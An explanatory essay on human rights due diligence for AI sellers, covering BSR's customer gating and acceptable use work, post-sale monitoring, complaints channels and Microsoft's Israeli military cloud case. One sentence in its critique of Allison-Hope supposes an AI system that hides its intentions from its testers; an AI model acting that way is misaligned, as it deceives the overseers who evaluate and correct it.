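People who work on AI disagree about whether to focus on harm it is doing now, such as discrimination and surveillance, or on long-term risks, such as AI with the wrong values destroying or enslaving humanity. In 2024 Allison-Hope firmly favored focusing on present harm. He argued that this work also prepares us for long-term risk, because it lets us develop and test safeguards and improve regulation.

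He does borrow scenario planning from the long-term side. An assessor describes several plausible futures, asks what harm a product might do in each, and prepares a response. In one future, governments might use the summariser to clear a backlog of asylum cases, and in another, courts might accept its summaries as evidence. After a workshop on the method, Allison-Hope and Hannah Darnton wrote in BSR's *Four Reflections on the Human Rights Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that they believed nobody had combined it with human rights due diligence since the UNGPs appeared. In 2020 he called early pilots very promising but gave no examples of what they had uncovered. The method suits general-purpose models well because an assessor can work through a handful of futures even when she can't list every use.

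Allison-Hope's argument that near-term work prepares us for long-term risk is only partly convincing. Misuse reporting, continuous monitoring and competent regulators would help with almost any AI risk, but correcting a hiring tool's bias teaches us little about controlling a system that hides its intentions from its testers. The UNGPs may not support his priorities either, because they put the most severe harms first. Human extinction is as severe and irreversible as harm can be, so anyone who thinks it reasonably likely could use his own standard to argue for working on it now.

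### Who pays for the assessment?

Google paid for the celebrity assessment, and companies commission most such work. An assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. BSR kept editorial control over what it wrote about Google, which protects the wording. But a client can still influence which product the assessor studies, when the assessor studies it and with what data, and how much of the result others see.

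The published record contains little that outsiders can check. BSR wrote in its summary that the work with Google had produced a service with "a lower human rights risk profile". In their post, Allison-Hope and colleagues described the risk profile as "significantly lower". Neither text supports its claim with a measurement. In *Respecting rights*, Google later cited the assessment as one of the ways it had ensured that it was following its own AI principles. According to BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), BSR and others had by then carried out many standalone assessments of AI for companies, and none had been published in full.

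Allison-Hope acknowledges some of the tensions in this work, including whether the budget is big enough to consult people properly, how much of the analysis an assessor can share with them, and whether the company will listen to the results. He thinks the field has become much better at handling these. He doesn't mention the assessor's interest in being hired again.

Paid assessments have a reasonable defence. The UNGPs make companies responsible for assessing their own impacts, so the company has to pay for the work, and an invited assessor can get changes made before launch. An outside critic would have seen Google's service only after it was finished. Publishing assessments would address much of the remaining worry, particularly if companies included the recommendations they rejected. Allison-Hope argued in 2020 that assessments should reach an audience beyond the company, and he welcomed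 companies that published them. Under Article 27, deployers will be able to write their own assessments, which is less independent than hiring BSR, but most deployers will have to show a regulator the results.

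## What should a company find out before it sells AI to a customer?

A company that knows which uses of its AI would be dangerous still has to find out whether a particular customer plans one of them. Banks do a similar check, called "know your customer", to learn who a new client is and where the money comes from. Allison-Hope and Hodge stressed the importance of this approach along the AI value chain in the third of their 2018 papers for BSR.

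BSR's 2019 advice to refuse sales to "those most likely to misuse" a product is hard to act on because a company that sells online may have only a card number for most of its customers. *Responsible Product Use in the SaaS Sector* (Darnton and Allison-Hope, 2021) addresses this problem for online subscription software ("software as a service", or SaaS).

### Acceptable use and customer gating

In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business and the Google and Apple app stores cut off Parler, a social network, for breaking their terms. Companies that supplied less visible services were much less sure what they should do about customers like Parler. Ten companies formed a working group with BSR, which interviewed them, read existing policies and kept editorial control over the resulting paper.

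BSR found that many acceptable use policies, the contract terms that forbid certain uses, read as if companies had added clauses one at a time in response to the news. It proposed building these policies in two layers. The base layer, much the same for most companies, would ban technical abuse, conduct such as fraud and harassment, and content such as hate speech, and would explain how the company enforces the bans. The custom layer would depend on the product. For example, a company whose customers publish comments from the public might require them to moderate those comments, and one that transmits data might forbid using it to discriminate.

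The custom layer probably matters more for a seller of AI, because a general ban on illegal activity doesn't cover uses that are harmful but lawful, such as identifying everyone at a peaceful protest in a country where doing so is legal.

BSR uses "customer gating" to mean setting rules for whom a company will sell to. These rules can be based on industry, intended use or location. BSR offers eight questions for setting them, rather than a list of banned customers. The questions include what harm the company wants to prevent, which customers it has already turned away and why, and whether refusing customers might restrict free expression or access to technology. Another is which customers the company would drop under pressure from staff, campaigners or the press. This question is useful because a company that would give in to such pressure should probably reconsider the sale before signing.

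The questions have two weaknesses. They are about types of customer, so they help a company write its rules but don't help a salesperson decide what to ask the police force. They also give a lot of weight to the company's own values, including a possible "ethos of maintaining neutrality", although under the UNGPs a company has the same responsibility whether or not it considers itself neutral. The paper doesn't try to interpret the UNGPs in detail.

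How much a company can check depends largely on how it sells. BSR sorts SaaS companies by this and by whether their users share content, and suggests a different emphasis for each group:

| | Sales team handles the sign-up | Customer signs up alone online |
|---|---|---|
| **Open platform:** sharing content is the main service | More chances to refuse; more chances to look for misuse; policy mainly about content | Fewer chances to refuse; more chances to look for misuse; policy mainly about content |
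| **Closed platform:** technical infrastructure only | More chances to refuse; more reliance on reports and usage data; policy mainly about purpose | Fewer chances to refuse; more reliance on reports and usage data; policy mainly about purpose |

"Open" here has nothing to do with releasing an AI model openly for anyone to download.

### Two sales of the same model

Suppose a company runs an AI model that reads text and images on its own servers and sells access to it. Customers don't share content with each other through the model, so it is closer to a closed platform. Its customers are a police force that wants to search phones seized from suspects, and an anonymous programmer building an app that reads prospective tenants' social media posts and tells landlords whom to avoid.

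The police contract takes months to negotiate, so the sales team has time to ask whether officers need a warrant for each phone, whether anyone will check the model's findings before an arrest, and whether the force will also search the phones of witnesses and victims. The seller can also look up court judgments against the force and talk to local civil liberties groups. It can refuse before signing, at renewal, or when the force asks to add a new use. After signing, it can see how heavily the force uses the model, so it can notice if a force that expected to search 40 phones a month seems to be searching 4,000. But it probably can't see whose phones they are, because the force won't let a supplier read its evidence.

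The programmer signs up in two minutes with an email address, and the seller has no conversation in which to ask questions. BSR says a seller in this position has "fewer (not zero!)" chances to refuse. The seller could ask every customer to state a purpose, require proof of identity before heavy use, and keep the riskiest functions for customers it has vetted, as Google did with celebrity recognition. The programmer can lie about the purpose. The seller's best chance comes later, when the programmer sends thousands of requests for the model to rate named people as tenants. Software could spot that pattern if the terms allow the seller to look. The seller can then close the account, though the programmer may open another.

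So the seller knows far more about the police force than about the programmer before the sale, but it may find the programmer easier to monitor afterwards, because the programmer has less power to insist on secrecy.

Darnton and Allison-Hope were writing about subscription software in general, so their approach doesn't fully fit AI models. What they call a closed platform mostly stores or carries customers' material, but a model also produces material, so the seller needs rules about content as well as purpose. The seller can also train the model to refuse certain requests, which works even when the seller doesn't know who the customer is. The matrix doesn't cover this. If a customer can download the model and run it on its own machines, the seller can't see how it is used or switch it off, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on the decision to sell.

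### How much can the seller see after the sale?

Allison-Hope accepts that privacy controls often keep a seller from seeing what its customers do. A hospital's software supplier, for example, shouldn't read patients' notes to check for misuse. Tekisalp, Ansari and Darnton followed up the 2021 paper for BSR, working with a group of seven companies. In *Human Rights Assessment of the Software-as-a-Service Sector*, BSR again found that suppliers often had little insight into how customers used their products.

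Privacy is only part of the explanation. The Global Network Initiative's *SaaS Case Study* (2022) describes an invented company that sells personnel and sales software to retailers through resellers. The company can see which features customers use most but would need their permission to learn more. It has never enforced its acceptable use policy. It leaves checks on buyers to the resellers, who look only at export controls, sanctions and corruption. Its sales staff don't want to slow deals, it doubts it could review every risky customer, and it suspects resellers would hide misuse for fear of punishment. Most of these obstacles are commercial, and the company could remove several if it were willing to lose some sales.

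A seller can also learn a lot without reading anyone's data. *Reassessing Corporate Due Diligence Standards in Dual-Use Technology Supply Chains* (Walia and Durani, 2025) discusses Utimaco, a German company that makes software for intercepting communications. Datafusion, a company in the United Arab Emirates, built the software into larger monitoring centres and exported them to telecoms providers in Pakistan, which had to give the intelligence agencies direct access. The software included a system for managing warrants, but a court case revealed that the authorities had not used it to file a single warrant in over a decade.

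Utimaco could have asked, without learning the content of any call, whether anyone was using the warrant system. Walia and Durani argue that contracts with intermediaries should require independent checks of this kind and reports of breaches, and should state clear grounds for ending the relationship. The seller in our police example could require a monthly count of phones searched and warrants recorded, and suspend the service if the numbers didn't match. It would have to put these terms in the contract at the start, when it has the most leverage. A dishonest force could still falsify the count, but it would have to do so in a written report every month.

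### What if the customer buys from someone else?

Allison-Hope says one of his biggest worries is that when a company refuses a sale, the customer may just buy from another supplier. He says law enforcement agencies buy surveillance services from companies that Meta has banned, and buy products that the largest companies won't sell. The smaller suppliers, which he calls "little tech", attract less scrutiny but can reach customers worldwide very quickly.

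How much a refusal to sell achieves depends on what else the customer can buy. A refusal may protect people for years if only one company makes a tool that works, but if six companies sell similar models, a police force that one of them turns away will probably have a replacement within weeks. The company that refused still avoids becoming involved in the harm, but its refusal may make no difference to the people whose phones the police search.

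A company might conclude that it should make the sale, on strict conditions, to keep out a worse supplier. Sometimes it will be right, but almost any company could make this argument about almost any sale. The argument shouldn't count for much unless the company can name the likely replacement and show that its own conditions would work.

Allison-Hope puts more hope in measures that also reach smaller suppliers. His example is the spyware company NSO Group. After researchers exposed its activities, most investors avoided it, and the Biden administration barred US federal agencies from using commercial spyware that foreign governments could use to violate human rights. He adds that "countless other NSO Groups remain". The example supports regulation more than gating, because a government order can cover every supplier of a product, while a seller can refuse only its own sales.

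### Whether to sell to the police or the military

Allison-Hope concedes that a company could complete every check described so far and still not know whether to sell to the police or the military. He says the answer is often to go ahead "but only under these conditions".

Conditions on a sale can settle more cases than Allison-Hope suggests. If the police force refuses to log its searches, or national law lets an intelligence agency ignore the contract, the seller's conditions can't be met and it should refuse the sale. The UNGPs don't resolve the disagreement that can remain when the force accepts every condition and the seller can verify compliance. Some of the company's engineers may still object to building tools for the police at all, while others may think it wrong to deny detectives a tool that finds kidnapped children.

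Allison-Hope thinks companies listen too much to experts in rich countries and should give priority to the people a decision directly affects, as Principle 18 of the UNGPs does. He has repeatedly found that when companies consider operating in conflict zones and other high-risk places, outsiders stress the risks of being there, while people inside the country stress the value of well-run companies. He thinks the rush to leave Russia and Myanmar may have made things worse for some people there. This is a good reason to consult local people before refusing a sale, but his finding may not apply to surveillance, because people who want a reliable mobile network in their country may not want its army to have better search software.

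### Who should handle complaints?

Suppose the model misreads a joke in a man's messages as a threat, and the police arrest him. In their 2022 submission, Allison-Hope and five colleagues at BSR said remedy in sales to businesses and governments "needs exploring". They had considered whether an AI seller should run a complaints channel itself or require the buyer to set one up, and how to divide responsibility for remedy among sellers, integrators and customers, but they didn't give an answer.

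In its 2021 paper, BSR recommended that each company set up a channel for reports about how people use its products, or add one to its existing hotline. It noted that very few companies had a channel designed for this. The paper distinguished between reporting misuse, which anyone might do, and seeking remedy for a harm one has suffered, though a single channel can handle both.

In the police case, the man should probably be able to complain to both the force and the seller. Only the force can release him and correct his record, but it may not want to admit the mistake, and only the seller would notice that people in several cities were complaining about the same kind of error. He can't use the seller's channel unless he knows whose model the police used, so the contract should require the force to tell him. With the tenant-rating app, the seller can hardly rely on a programmer it can't identify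 to hear complaints fairly, so its own channel may be the only one a rejected tenant can use.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's dealings with the Israel Ministry of Defense are a hard test of this approach, because the company already had an acceptable use policy and a public commitment to human rights. In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) published the results of a first review. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

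In early August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in a system for monitoring Palestinians, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The Guardian's sources said the system stored recordings of civilians' phone calls. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for one unit of Israel's defense ministry.

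Microsoft restricted certain uses but kept the ministry as a customer, and Smith said that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. A seller can only impose such a narrow restriction if it can tell one use from another, which Microsoft had failed to do in May.

Microsoft eventually investigated in the way BSR advises for closed platforms, by relying on reports and usage data. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails, without opening the ministry's files. The evidence included how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026) objects that the newspaper found the misuse and Microsoft's own due diligence did not. The objection is fair, because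 Microsoft could have asked why a military customer needed so much storage even though privacy kept it from listening to the recordings.

The case also suggests that Allison-Hope's worry about smaller suppliers is too narrow. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reports that intelligence sources told the Guardian the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. If it did, Microsoft's replacement was another of the world's largest technology companies. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

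Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026 and promised stronger checks before it signs national security contracts (The National, *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use*, 2026). It will also periodically review whether customers comply with its acceptable use policy, especially in conflict zones or when political circumstances change (Ynet, *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review*). These reviews address the main failure, as long as Microsoft looks at usage data and doesn't just ask the customer.

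Employees will get new ways to raise concerns, including anonymously. This is sensible because people inside a company or an army are often the only ones who know about secret surveillance. A Palestinian whose calls the unit recorded would be unlikely to use even a well-designed Microsoft complaints channel, because she would have no way of knowing that the recordings existed or which company stored them.
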